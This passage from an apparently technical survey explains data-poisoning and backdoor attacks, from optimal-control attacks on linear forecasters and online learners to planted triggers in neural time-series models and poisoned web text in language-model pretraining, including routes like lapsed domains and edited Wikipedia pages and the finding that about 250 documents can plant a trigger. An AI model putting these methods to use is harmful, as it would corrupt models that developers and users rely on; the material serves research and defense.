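u = −(Bᵀq_{t+1} + 2BᵀP_{t+1}Ax) / (2(λ + BᵀP_{t+1}B))

This is a version of the linear-quadratic regulator. Alice can compute every P and q before the attack begins, and each day she only has to put the current state into the formula. The noise variance appears only in r, so a noisier environment raises her expected cost without changing her policy. Her last push is always zero, since it could affect only forecasts she doesn't care about.

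### How a greedy attack defeats itself

Looking ahead saved Alice only about 2% in the two-day example. In another of Chen and Zhu's tests, it made the difference between success and disaster. The environment oscillates around zero, following

x(t+1) = 0.4x(t) − 0.3x(t−1) − 0.7x(t−2) + noise

Bob's weights are almost the same, at 0.41, −0.29 and −0.68. Alice wants his next-day forecasts to trace an oscillation half as large. Over 50 runs of 15 steps each, her mean cost was 133.9 with no attack and 11.5 with the optimal policy. A greedy policy, which minimizes only the cost of the current push and the forecast right after it, had a mean cost of 1,492, far higher than with no attack.

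The greedy attacker sets the newest value so that the next forecast lands near her target. But that value stays among Bob's inputs for two more days, and on the second day its weight is −0.68, while the newest value's weight is only 0.41. If she raises one value by 1, she has to raise the value two days later by 0.68/0.41 = 1.66 to cancel the effect, and that larger change needs a still larger correction. The penalty on effort slows this growth but doesn't stop it. Putting the greedy formula into the environment's equation gives a series that eventually grows by about 22% per step. The optimal policy allows some error in today's forecast to avoid a bigger problem later.

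### Re-planning in a nonlinear environment

The backward recursion requires linear dynamics. For nonlinear environments, Chen and Zhu use model predictive control. Alice plans several steps ahead but carries out only the first push. She then observes the environment's new state, which noise has also affected, and plans again from there.

To make each plan, the attacker sets the future noise to zero and simulates the environment under a trial sequence of pushes. She then approximates the dynamics as linear around the simulated path, solves the resulting linear problem and adjusts the pushes, repeating these steps until the pushes hardly change.

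A single straight-line approximation would not be enough, as one of Chen and Zhu's environments illustrates. Without noise, tomorrow's value is 2x/(1 + 0.8x²), where x is today's value. Raising today's value by 0.1 raises tomorrow's by 0.2 near x = 0, has almost no effect near x = 1.12, and lowers tomorrow's by about 0.025 near x = 2.

They tested the method on a model of quarterly growth in US real GNP, fitted to data from 1947 to 1991. The model switches between four linear rules, depending on whether growth is rising and whether it was positive in the previous quarter. Bob uses an AR(2) model, and Alice wants every forecast he makes for the tenth quarter to be 1% growth. The mean costs were 6.87 × 10⁻⁴ without an attack, 3.03 × 10⁻⁴ with re-planning and 3.23 × 10⁻⁴ with the greedy policy, so planning ahead helped only a little in this test.

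The attack would be absurd in practice. In the run that Chen and Zhu plot, the re-planning attacker added 5.9 percentage points to growth in a single quarter, although the standard deviation of the model's noise is at most 1.3 points. This brought Bob's forecast for the tenth quarter to 0.84%. His long-range forecasts tend towards 0.76% anyway, and a value from five quarters earlier has a weight of only about 0.04 in them. Alice could justify such large changes because λ was only about 0.001.

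### Learning the models during the attack

Chen and Zhu's black-box attacker first watches the environment and Bob's forecasts without interfering. She then fits a linear model to each, using a window of recent steps and allowing for her own pushes. Fitting a model to Bob's forecasts is, in effect, system identification on her victim. She plans as if both models were correct, makes one push, and refits them with the new observation.

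Chen and Zhu tested this on the nonlinear environment above, with noise added. Alice wanted next-day forecasts of 2 and observed for 17 steps before acting. Over 100 runs, her mean cost was 4.20, compared with 1.43 for an attacker who waited just as long but knew both models. In the run they plot, the series behaves chaotically between steps 20 and 25, and the forecasts then settle near the target. They attribute the chaotic period to the need for system identification.

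The choice of environment probably contributed to that drawback. Left alone, the environment hovers around 1.12, where its curve is flat, so watching it can teach Alice little about how it will respond once she pushes it elsewhere. The swings also risk alerting Bob.

### Teaching one example at a time

Bob's model never changed in any of these attacks. But many learners update their model each time a new item arrives, and an attacker can steer such a learner gradually. This is a training-set attack spread over time, in which the state is the model and each action is a training item.

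Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, look for the shortest sequence of examples that takes a learner from one model to another. Their learner does least squares by gradient descent:

w(t+1) = w(t) − η(w(t)·x − y)x

The teacher can choose any x of length up to 1 and any y between −1 and 1. The obvious greedy approach is to always give the example that brings the model closest to the target. For η = 0.01, the table compares this approach with moving the model in a straight line towards the target and with the shortest sequence the solver found.

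| Starting weights | Target weights | Shortest found | Straight line | Greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 148 | 161 | 233 |
| (4, 0) | (0, 2) | 221 | 330 | 721 |
| (8, 0) | (0, 4) | 292 | 867 | 2,667 |
| (16, 0) | (0, 8) | 346 | 2,849 | 10,581 |

The paper prints the starts and targets the other way round, which can't be right. Under its limits, no example can raise the sum of the squared weights by much more than 0.005, so going from (0, 8) to (16, 0) would take more than 38,000 steps.

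The same limit explains why the greedy teacher is slow. Take a learner with a single weight of 8. The example x = 1, y = −1 moves the weight 0.09 towards zero. The best example for moving it away from zero, x = 1/16, y = 1, moves it only 0.0003. Shrinking this weight is therefore almost 300 times as fast as growing it. The greedy teacher moves quickly towards the target at first, but ends up with weights that are too small and has to grow them in tiny steps the rest of the way. The shortest sequence takes a detour that keeps the steps large.

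Lessard and colleagues use Pontryagin's maximum principle, a set of conditions that every optimal path must satisfy, to analyse the problem. For very small steps, they prove that some optimal path always lies in a plane, even if the learner has thousands of weights, so the search needs only two dimensions. Satisfying Pontryagin's conditions doesn't guarantee that a path is optimal. In one example, two paths of different durations both satisfied them.

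The result is also a fixed sequence, not a policy, so it can't adjust when small numerical errors build up and push the learner off the planned path. Lessard and colleagues suggest using model predictive control to correct this.

### Altering data as they arrive

An attacker rarely supplies all of a learner's data. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2020) studies a setting where other people produce the items and Alice sees each one just before Bob's learner does. She can alter that item, but she can't change earlier ones and doesn't know what will come next. The state consists of Bob's current model and the new item. Alice minimizes a sum over all steps, where each step adds the size of her alteration plus λ times a measure of how far the model is from her target, and later steps are discounted by a factor γ per step.

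Alice doesn't know the distribution that produces the items, so she approximates it with the items she has already seen. Zhang and colleagues describe two ways to do this. She can sample future items from the past ones, plan her alterations for the next h steps, make only the first alteration, and then plan again. Or she can use reinforcement learning to train a neural network as her policy before the attack begins, so she doesn't have to solve a new planning problem at every step.

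In their synthetic test, Bob's learner keeps two cluster centres and moves them slightly towards each new item, with the nearer centre moving more. The items come from two bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The cluster centres start at −2 and 2 and would normally move inwards, but Alice wants them at −3 and 3. The discounted costs after 500 steps were:

| Attacker | Cost |
|---|---|
| None | 3,643 |
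| Greedy | 3,372 |
| Planning and re-planning | 1,265 |
| Trained policy | 1,267 |
| Knows all future items | 1,256 |

A simplified version with one centre shows where the greedy attacker goes wrong. Suppose the centre is at 2, Alice wants it at 3, and the next item is at 1. The learner moves the centre 1% of the way towards each item. If Alice squares both the change to the item and the centre's distance from 3, with λ = 10, the greedy choice is to move the item from 1 to 1.10. The centre still falls to 1.991. She would have to move the item to 2 just to keep the centre in place.

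Greedy makes such a small change because it counts only the immediate benefit. The effect of an alteration on the centre fades by just 1% per step, so with γ = 0.99 its total discounted benefit is about 50 times its immediate benefit. The attackers that plan make large changes early to move the centres quickly towards the target, then need only smaller changes to keep them there.

Planning performed within 1% of an attacker who knew the future. This case is favourable for Alice because the items are drawn independently from a fixed distribution, so past items are a good guide to later ones. They might not be in a market or a news feed where the distribution changes partway through.

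Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what her ignorance can cost her. If her estimated distribution differs from the true one by at most ε in total, her expected cost exceeds the optimum by no more than

γ × C × ε / (1 − γ)²

where C is the highest possible cost of one step. For γ = 0.99 this is 9,900Cε. But no policy can cost more than 100C in total, so the limit is informative only if ε is below about 0.01. The attacks in the test did much better than the theorem can promise.

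They also report near-optimal attacks on real data, against both clustering and logistic regression. For logistic regression, the greedy attacker is not a meaningful comparison. The cost function, as printed, evaluates Bob's model before the altered item has changed it, so altering an item cannot reduce the immediate cost that a greedy attacker minimizes.

The earlier *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) assumes that Alice sees the whole data stream in advance. It distinguishes a semi-online setting, in which only the final model matters, from a fully online one, in which the model is in use throughout. Learners were more vulnerable in the semi-online setting. They were also more vulnerable when their step size shrank quickly, and one likely reason is that clean items arriving late can then do little to undo earlier damage. The later *Attacks on Online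 Learners* treats Wang and Chaudhuri's setting as effectively offline and counts only a few studies as genuinely online. One of these, *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues), studies attacks meant to disrupt the learner immediately rather than steer it over the long run.

### Learners that choose their own data

Alice's timing matters even more if Bob's model determines what he observes next. Zhu gives the example of a multi-armed bandit, a learner that repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward for that one. Alice wants it to keep picking a particular option, and she can change each reward before the learner receives it. The state consists of how often the learner has tried each option and the average reward it has received from each. At each step, Alice is penalized by the square of her change to the reward, plus a further penalty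 if the learner picked a different option from the one she wants.

Suppose an unwanted option has given a reward of 1 on each of nine tries. To bring its average down to zero on the tenth, Alice has to change a reward of 1 to −9, at an attack cost of 100. If she had lowered every reward by 1 from the start, the total attack cost over ten tries would have been only 10. The learner would probably also have stopped choosing the option sooner, leaving her fewer rewards to change.

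Zhu points out that this way of counting assumes that costs add up over time, but the risk of detection may not, since ten small changes in a row can look more suspicious than the same ten spread over a year. As a general defence, he suggests limiting how far an attacker's actions can move the learner. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) applies a similar standard to learners that update by gradient descent. It calls a defence weak if a simple attack can reach its target model with few poisoned examples, and strong if no attack can reach it, however many poisoned examples it uses.

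## Neural forecasters: altered inputs and planted triggers

A linear AR model predicts one value from a few past values. A neural forecaster may take hundreds of series as input at once, such as those from the 358 traffic sensors in PEMS03, a standard California highway dataset. Many output a whole block of future values, sometimes hundreds of steps long, in one pass instead of feeding each prediction back in. Others feed predictions back in but output a probability distribution at each step.

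The main difference for Alice, when she attacks the inputs, is that the effect of her changes depends on the true values, so no fixed matrix B describes it. She has to compute a new gradient for every input window and can generally expect to find only a local optimum.

### Forecasts drawn at random

DeepAR, a forecaster in Amazon's SageMaker toolkit, predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next value. It then draws a random value from that distribution and feeds it back in to predict the following value. Bob repeats this process many times and averages the results, for example to estimate a price ten days ahead. To shift his estimate, Alice needs the gradient of an average over random draws.

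Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared two ways to estimate this gradient. The score-function method weights each simulated result by how much a change in the inputs would alter its log-probability. The reparametrization method writes each draw as μ + ησ, where η is random noise that doesn't depend on the inputs. Once Alice fixes the noise, she can differentiate each simulated path with respect to the inputs.

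Suppose the latest value is x = 2 and each of the next two values is half the previous one plus new noise with σ = 1. Raising x by 1 raises the expected second forecast by 0.25. Reparametrization gives exactly this value on every path. The score-function estimates also average 0.25, but their standard deviation is about 0.66, so Alice would need more than 4,000 paths to reduce the standard error to 0.01. Dang-Nhu and colleagues found that reparametrization produced the better attacks in tests on stock trading and electricity consumption.

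### Choosing the moment

An attacker on a live feed also has to decide when to act. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the model, sees only recent data and alters fewer than 10% of time steps. Bob's forecaster is a small convolutional network that predicts household power use one step ahead. A second model gives an interval that should contain the true value with a chosen probability. Whenever the current interval is among the widest tenth of recent ones, Alice moves the inputs along the gradient that raises Bob's error.

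On data from 25 houses in Texas, the error in Bob's forecasts at the attacked steps was up to 2.42 times as large under this attack as under one that ignores the intervals. This ratio is not a comparison with undisturbed forecasts.

Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues describe these steps as the ones where the model is most confident, but a wide interval means the model is least certain. Bob's errors there would probably be large even without an attack. With one gradient method, tripling the allowed disturbance raised the error at Alice's chosen steps only from 0.241 to 0.289, while the error under the unselective attack rose from 0.100 to 0.177. Extrapolating the first trend to zero disturbance gives an error of about 0.22, so much of the 2.42 may come from choosing steps that are hard to forecast. The clean error at those steps would settle the question, but the published comparison omits it.

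### Planting a trigger

Alice can also plant a backdoor in the model before Bob deploys it. In *BACKTIME*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) plant one whose trigger produces a target pattern in the forecast, such as a cone-shaped rise and fall, rather than a target class label as in a classifier. They say theirs is the first backdoor attack on forecasts of several series at once.

Alice poisons the training series in three steps:

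1. She chooses the series she wants to control, 30% of them in the main experiments.
2. She trains a clean model and picks the 3% of time steps where its forecasts are worst. In a trial on PEMS03 with a fixed trigger, models learned the target pattern most readily at such times.
3. At each chosen time, she overwrites the four preceding values with the trigger and the seven following values with the pattern.

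The attacker sets the trigger and the pattern as offsets from the last untouched value. The trigger can differ from that value by at most 0.2 standard deviations, and the pattern by at most 0.4. If the value is 200 and the standard deviation is 100, the trigger stays between 180 and 220 and the pattern between 160 and 240.

A small neural network generates the triggers from the six values before each one and a graph of how similar the chosen series are in their slow trends. The graph is useful because a trigger that works on one series often works on similar ones. The network uses no later values, so Alice can also run it on live data.

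Training the generator is a bilevel problem. Lin and colleagues alternate between training a substitute forecaster on the poisoned data and improving the triggers against it. They hold the substitute fixed while updating the triggers, so the gradient captures how a trigger affects the current substitute but not how it would change the next round of training.

Bob cuts his series into overlapping windows of 12 past and 12 future steps, so many windows contain only part of the attack. The generator's objective counts a window only if its past contains the whole trigger, and weights it by the share of the pattern in its future. A window whose past ends right after the trigger has weight 1, the window one step later has weight 6/7, and so on.

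### How close the forecasts come

Lin and colleagues measure success by the average absolute error between the triggered forecast and the target pattern. They compare BackTime with three simpler ways to choose a trigger. "Random" reuses one random trigger, "Inverse" runs a forecaster backwards from the target pattern, and "Manhattan" finds the real stretch of data most like the pattern and copies what came before it. The table averages the error over three forecasting networks. The "no attack" column gives the error between a clean model's ordinary forecasts and the pattern.

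| Data set | No attack | Random | Inverse | Manhattan | BackTime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS03 (traffic) | 35.62 | 21.99 | 21.07 | 21.85 | 17.52 |
| PEMS04 (traffic) | 46.82 | 30.01 | 26.17 | 30.95 | 26.17 |
| PEMS08 (traffic) | 40.66 | 34.69 | 30.39 | 24.47 | 21.48 |
| Weather | 94.43 | 23.76 | 65.56 | 73.88 | 15.49 |
| ETTm1 (electricity) | 2.58 | 1.59 | 1.53 | 1.82 | 1.41 |

On PEMS03, the poisoned models matched the pattern about as closely as they forecast real traffic. Their average error on real traffic was 18.23, compared with 17.27 after clean training, so Bob would see little loss of accuracy.

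BackTime's lead over the simple triggers is less consistent. Inverse ties with it on PEMS04, and all three simple triggers beat it on that data set when the victim uses the FEDformer network. Random does best in that case, with an error of 16.67 against BackTime's 25.92. Lin and colleagues nevertheless write that BackTime beats every alternative on PEMS04 for every network. They also report a 52.64% reduction in error on PEMS08, but their table gives 47%. Inverse and Manhattan may exceed the limit on the trigger's size, which would give them an advantage over BackTime.

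To measure stealth, they ran two anomaly detectors to find the altered stretches. The detectors scored between 0.50 and 0.65 in area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The same detectors did better in later tests on three sets of electricity data, including ETTm1, scoring 0.60 to 0.80.

### Delaying the pattern

BackTime's pattern starts right after the trigger in every chosen series. *Beyond Immediate Activation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lets Alice set a separate delay for each series, so a false jam could appear in the forecast for one road immediately and for another later. The generator receives the desired delay as a smooth bump centred on the chosen step. One version builds on BackTime's generator, and the other on an inverse forecaster.

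The table gives the error at the positions where the pattern should appear, averaged over three networks.

| Data set | Random | Manhattan | BackTime | Delayed, BackTime-style | Delayed, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | 13.42 | 7.39 | 23.22 | 3.68 | 3.48 |
| PEMS03 | 23.26 | 18.61 | 22.04 | 17.21 | 19.72 |
| PEMS04 | 32.04 | 38.54 | 30.75 | 27.85 | 27.40 |
| PEMS08 | 27.33 | 32.58 | 25.10 | 17.52 | 17.79 |
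| ETTh1 (electricity) | 3.73 | 3.51 | 2.74 | 2.90 | 2.22 |

Copying a trigger from real data works better than BackTime on Weather and PEMS03, and better than the inverse version of the new attack on PEMS03. BackTime was at a disadvantage because each of its generators learned a single delay, while the test used random delays for every series.

Liu and colleagues motivate the attack with a scenario in which false congestion appears two and a half hours after the trigger. The delays in their experiments are much shorter. The forecasts cover 12 steps and the pattern takes up seven, so a complete pattern can be delayed by at most five steps, or 25 minutes on the traffic data.

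### Longer forecasts

A four-step trigger has little influence on a forecast hundreds of steps long. *BadTime* (Xiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) attacks forecasts of 96 to 720 steps, but it gives Alice more power. Bob sends his data and model design to an outside company for training. Alice runs that company, so she can change the training procedure as well as the data.

Alice picks the input series with the most influence on her target and places a piece of the trigger in each, at the delay where that series correlates best with the target. By default she poisons 10% of the training windows, mixing windows whose true future resembles the pattern with windows whose future is very different. This prevents the model from learning to associate the pattern with another feature the poisoned windows share. She also gives the poisoned examples their own term in the training objective so the clean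 data don't outweigh them.

In this setting, Alice also doesn't have to work around the double role that values play in a stored history. She edits each window separately during training, so she can change a value in one window and leave it unchanged in the next.

Over seven data sets and six networks, BadTime reduced the average error from 0.673 under BackTime to 0.288, while the error on clean inputs rose by less than 1% compared with clean training. For one network on hourly electricity data, the errors at different forecast lengths were:

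| Forecast length | No attack | BackTime | BadTime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 steps | 0.781 | 0.750 | 0.336 |
| 192 steps | 0.848 | 0.768 | 0.465 |
| 336 steps | 0.904 | 0.781 | 0.467 |
| 720 steps | 0.960 | 0.857 | 0.505 |

The pattern fills only about 55% of each forecast, so these errors also include ordinary forecasting error on the remaining steps.

Much of the advantage comes from controlling the training. When Xiang and colleagues changed only the trigger, using a fixed random one, the error at 96 steps was 0.525, compared with 0.312 for the full attack in the same series of tests. The random trigger achieved more than half of the full attack's reduction in error and did much better than BackTime's optimized trigger.

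### What the attacker must control

If Alice steers Bob's weights towards a target model, as in the 2019 attack on linear forecasters, she needs access to his data only once, but Bob has many chances to notice the skewed forecasts that follow. A backdoor leaves ordinary forecasts almost unchanged, but to use it Alice has to return and insert the trigger into the live inputs.

BackTime has a poisoning rate of 3%, but Alice needs access to more of the data than that. The rate counts only the points where a trigger meets a pattern, and each point involves 11 altered steps. If the altered stretches don't overlap, she changes up to 33% of the values in the chosen series, or about 10% of the whole training set. In PEMS03, the chosen series come from about 107 sensors. To use the backdoor on all of them, as in the experiments, she has to falsify four consecutive readings from each.

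The "future" values that Alice overwrites are old records by the time Bob trains his model, so someone who hosts or publishes the data set could change them. This would be harder for someone who has hijacked a few sensors, even though the trigger generator needs only past values. Alice has to know what happened next to find the moments that a clean model forecasts worst, so she needs the archive.

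An attacker with access to live inputs could also attack a clean model directly. The main comparisons for all three backdoors leave out this alternative, so they don't show how much the poisoning adds. A backdoor does have one clear advantage for Alice, because BackTime and the delayed attack don't require the details of Bob's model, while a gradient attack on his inputs needs those details or a good substitute.

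A supplier of pretrained models would have the same control over training as BadTime's attacker. Xiang and colleagues describe an earlier attack, BackTransfer, that plants triangular triggers in pretrained time-series classifiers and carries over to the tasks users adapt them for. BackTransfer changes class labels, so it is only indirect evidence about pretrained forecasters.

### Removing a backdoor

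Bob can try to repair a model after he receives it. Xiang and colleagues tested three repair methods against BadTime. Pruning removes the 90% of channels in one layer that are least active on clean data, fine-tuning retrains the model on clean data, and fine-pruning does both. The table shows the percentage of the backdoor removed, where 100% means that the triggered forecast is as far from the pattern as a clean model's forecast is. The percentages in the headings are the shares of the training data that Bob uses.

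| Data set | Pruning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 5% | Fine-tuning, 50% | Fine-pruning, 5% | Fine-pruning, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 34.2 | 52.0 | 88.8 | 67.9 | 96.3 |
| ETTm1 | 28.4 | 18.0 | 85.7 | 53.5 | 98.2 |
| Weather | 12.6 | 19.5 | 94.5 | 20.5 | 62.0 |

No method was best on all three data sets. Retraining on half the data worked fairly well, but Bob had outsourced the training to avoid that work. He also can't judge a repair by the model's error on clean inputs, which stayed close to a clean model's whether or not the backdoor was gone.

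Bob can instead filter the inputs. In *Breaking Boundaries*, Ilbert, Hoang and colleagues (2023) protect forecasts of wireless network traffic with a classifier that looks for disturbed inputs and a denoiser that cleans them before they reach the forecaster. The attack, which they call "poisoning", changes the inputs of an already trained forecaster. Their best model kept up to 92% of the original forecaster's performance on clean data, measured by squared error. On disturbed data, its squared error was up to 2.51 times lower than that of forecasters trained on disturbed examples.

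The classifier and denoiser learn from disturbances that maximize the forecaster's error, each no larger than a set fraction of the traffic data's range. A backdoor trigger can be much smaller and have a different shape, because the model has already learned to respond to it. A filter that stops the error-maximizing disturbances may therefore let a trigger through.

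## Poisoned text in the training of language models

A language model is also a forecaster, and most of the text it learns from comes from people whom Bob, its developer, has never met. At each position in a training document, the model gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss there is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually follows. If that probability was 25%, the loss is 1.39, and if it was 50%, the loss is 0.69. Training lowers the sum

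−Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

over all the tokens in the data. Each token is a target once and then part of the input for later tokens, so text has the same double role as the values in a forecaster's history.

Bob first uses this loss to pretrain the model on billions or trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. He then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of example conversations. He may also train it on pairs of better and worse answers, and on tasks whose results a program can check. Anyone who publishes text online can get it into the pretraining data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* that fine-tuning data often come from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but researchers know less about how practical that would be.

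### How outsiders' text gets in

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to guarantee that malicious items enter a dataset. Some datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker can buy a lapsed address and change the content that later downloaders receive. The attacker can also edit a site such as Wikipedia just before someone takes a snapshot, so that moderators have no time to undo the edit. Carlini and colleagues examined ten popular datasets and knew of no real attack on data of this kind. According to the survey *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), buying lapsed addresses could poison 0.01% of LAION-400M, a collection of captioned images, for about $60.

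A 2023 estimate was that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which Souly and colleagues convert to about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. Wikipedia has since become a smaller part of training corpora. Even an attacker who controlled all of it would control only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how many poisoned comments on public web pages would reach a training corpus. They replaced comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting any. Of about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, 3.4% had comments. The replaced comment survived conversion to plain text on 71.9% of those pages, and 5.5% of the pages where it survived passed the filters for format, language and quality. Overall, about 0.13% of pages would carry a poisoned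 comment into the corpus. At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents in.

That count includes all the pages that have no comments. If Alice posts only where she finds a comment section, and the crawler visits those pages, she needs about 6,300 comments. But the estimate assumes that she can post in every comment section. The comments also averaged only 37.5 words, so 250 of them contain far less poison than 250 whole documents. Some developers have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed strings of nonsense but kept about two-thirds of false claims written in normal prose.

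### Poison found by optimization

In most experiments on language models, the attacker writes the poisoned text directly. If she wants a trigger phrase to produce nonsense, she publishes documents in which nonsense follows the phrase. She doesn't need gradients or any knowledge of Bob's model, but anyone who searches the corpus for the phrase will find her documents.

Wallace, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models*, computed poisoned training examples that never mention the trigger phrase. With 50 such examples in its training data, a sentiment classifier frequently labelled texts "positive" if they contained the name of a film character. A language model poisoned with the same method wrote negative text when given the name of a phone.

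Their problem has the same bilevel form as Mei and Zhu's. Alice wants to minimize her loss on texts that contain the trigger, after Bob has trained on her examples. She approximates his training with a single gradient step, much as MetaPoison approximates training with a few steps, and differentiates her loss with respect to each word of the poison.

Words can't change by small amounts, so Alice uses the gradient of her loss to rank possible swaps. A language model represents each word by a list of numbers, its embedding. Suppose a word's embedding is (1, 0) and the gradient there is (0.5, −0.2). Replacing it with a word at (0, 1) changes the embedding by (−1, 1), which should lower her loss by 0.7. A word at (2, 1) should raise it by 0.3, so she prefers the word at (0, 1). These estimates can be wrong because they treat the loss as linear, while a swap changes the embedding by a large amount.

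Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025), in *Winter Soldier*, brought the gradient matching of *Witches' Brew* to pretraining. Their Alice owns a dataset and wants to find out whether Bob has trained on it. She chooses a secret prompt and a secret response, both made of random tokens, and leaves them out of her data. She then looks for poison that would move the weights in the same direction as the secret, by maximizing

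cos(gradient of the loss on the secret, gradient of the loss on the poison)

To make the search continuous, Alice replaces each token of the poison with a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary and gives the model the average embedding under that distribution. When the search ends, she draws real tokens from the distributions. The method is approximate because the drawn text may have a different gradient from the averaged embeddings and because, as in *Witches' Brew*, the gradients match only at the weights of her own model.

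The attack still worked on models with 135 million to 1.4 billion parameters when less than 0.005% of the training tokens were poisoned. Alice checks whether each token of the secret response is among the 20 tokens to which Bob's model gives the highest probability. If the model never saw her data, each secret token has about a 1 in 2,460 chance of being in the top 20, so the chance of at least three hits among 20 secret tokens is about 1 in 13 million. For the largest model, the probability of getting a result at least as good by chance was about 10⁻⁵⁵.

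This is overwhelming evidence that the model learned from the poison. It is weaker evidence that an attacker could make the model write a particular text, because a token in twentieth place counts as a hit. Putting the secret directly into the data worked better than the indirect method, but Bob could block it by filtering out text that the model has memorized. The computed poison has a different weakness: it is garbled, and a standard quality classifier rated every piece of it as low quality.

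### A fixed percentage or a fixed number

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, measured poison as a share of the corpus. They pretrained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters and tried to make them write nonsense, favour certain claims, comply with harmful requests, or reveal their prompts. When 0.1% of the data was poison, three of the four attacks still had a measurable effect after the researchers trained the models to be helpful and harmless chatbots, and the nonsense attack still had one at 0.001%.

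If an attacker must always poison a fixed share of the training data, Bob becomes safer as the data grows. Souly and colleagues tested this by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while models and corpora grew. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. The other 36 runs used only the two smallest model sizes, with about 10 or 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then random tokens, so that the model would learn to write gibberish after the trigger.

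The measure of success was the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. A rise of 50 means the text is noticeably broken. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size.

The table compares the two ways of counting. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. The last row is an extrapolation to a corpus that nobody tested.

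| Model | Training tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| – | 10 trillion | 0.000004% | 6 million |

Poisoning the largest model took no more than 250 documents. It would have taken about 5,400 if the necessary share of the training data had stayed at 0.0035%, so the attack does not require a fixed percentage for this behaviour.

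The experiment shows only that the number of poisoned documents needed lies between 100 and 250, so it does not prove that the number is exactly constant. The number could have grown by a factor of up to 2.5 while the data grew by a factor of 22. If it kept growing at that rate, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens would still require only about 740 poisoned documents. The models also learned the backdoor at similar points in training whatever their size, especially with 500 documents, which suggests that the true growth is slower.

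Souly and colleagues found the same pattern for two other behaviours. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. At poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5%, success depended mainly on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

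In the fine-tuning test, however, every poisoned example had a counterpart in which the model refused a harmful request that had no trigger. These refusals may have helped the model learn what the trigger meant, so the number of poisoned examples may not be the whole explanation.

None of these tests used optimized poison. An attack that did might need fewer than the 250 documents that a plain attack needed.

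### Why clean text may not dilute a backdoor

A small linear model shows how a fixed number of poisoned examples can be enough. Suppose a model's tendency towards some bad behaviour is w + vz, where z is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if not. Clean examples have no trigger and a target of 0. Alice adds ten examples with a target of 1, and Bob minimizes the squared error plus a penalty of 10(w² + v²). The table shows his results with and without the trigger in her examples.

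| Clean examples | Tendency after the trigger, poison with trigger | Tendency everywhere, poison without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.502 | 0.0098 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.500 | 0.00001 |

Clean examples never contain the trigger, so they don't affect v and can't undo the poison's effect on it. Without a trigger, Alice's ten examples affect the same weight as all the clean ones, which mostly determine its value. The toy model therefore suggests that the success of a backdoor should depend on the number of poisoned documents, and the success of an attack that is always active on their percentage. However, the result requires a penalty that stays fixed as the data grow, and a real network has no separate weight for a trigger.

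Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much worse a poisoned model predicts clean text. The relative rise in perplexity roughly followed Cεᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the data. If a were 1.5, for example, spreading the same poison through ten times as much data would cut the damage by a factor of about 32. They prove that a would generally be 2 if the loss depended smoothly on the data, but their fitted exponents were not whole numbers, which they attribute to rare, extreme items in the data. Both C and a also changed with model size and training time, so the poisoned share alone doesn't determine the damage.

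Graf and colleagues studied an attack without a trigger that made models favour one company over a competitor. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and kept the poisoned share of the training data fixed, so the largest model was trained on 20 times as much poisoned data as the smallest. Before fine-tuning, the effect was about the same at every size. If the effect depended only on the amount of poisoned data, the larger models should have shown a stronger preference, unless the effect had already reached its ceiling.

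### A harder behaviour to plant

Writing gibberish is an easy behaviour to learn. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that no one has shown that 250 documents can plant a behaviour as complex as stealing data, and that the largest model in the test was far smaller than the leading models.

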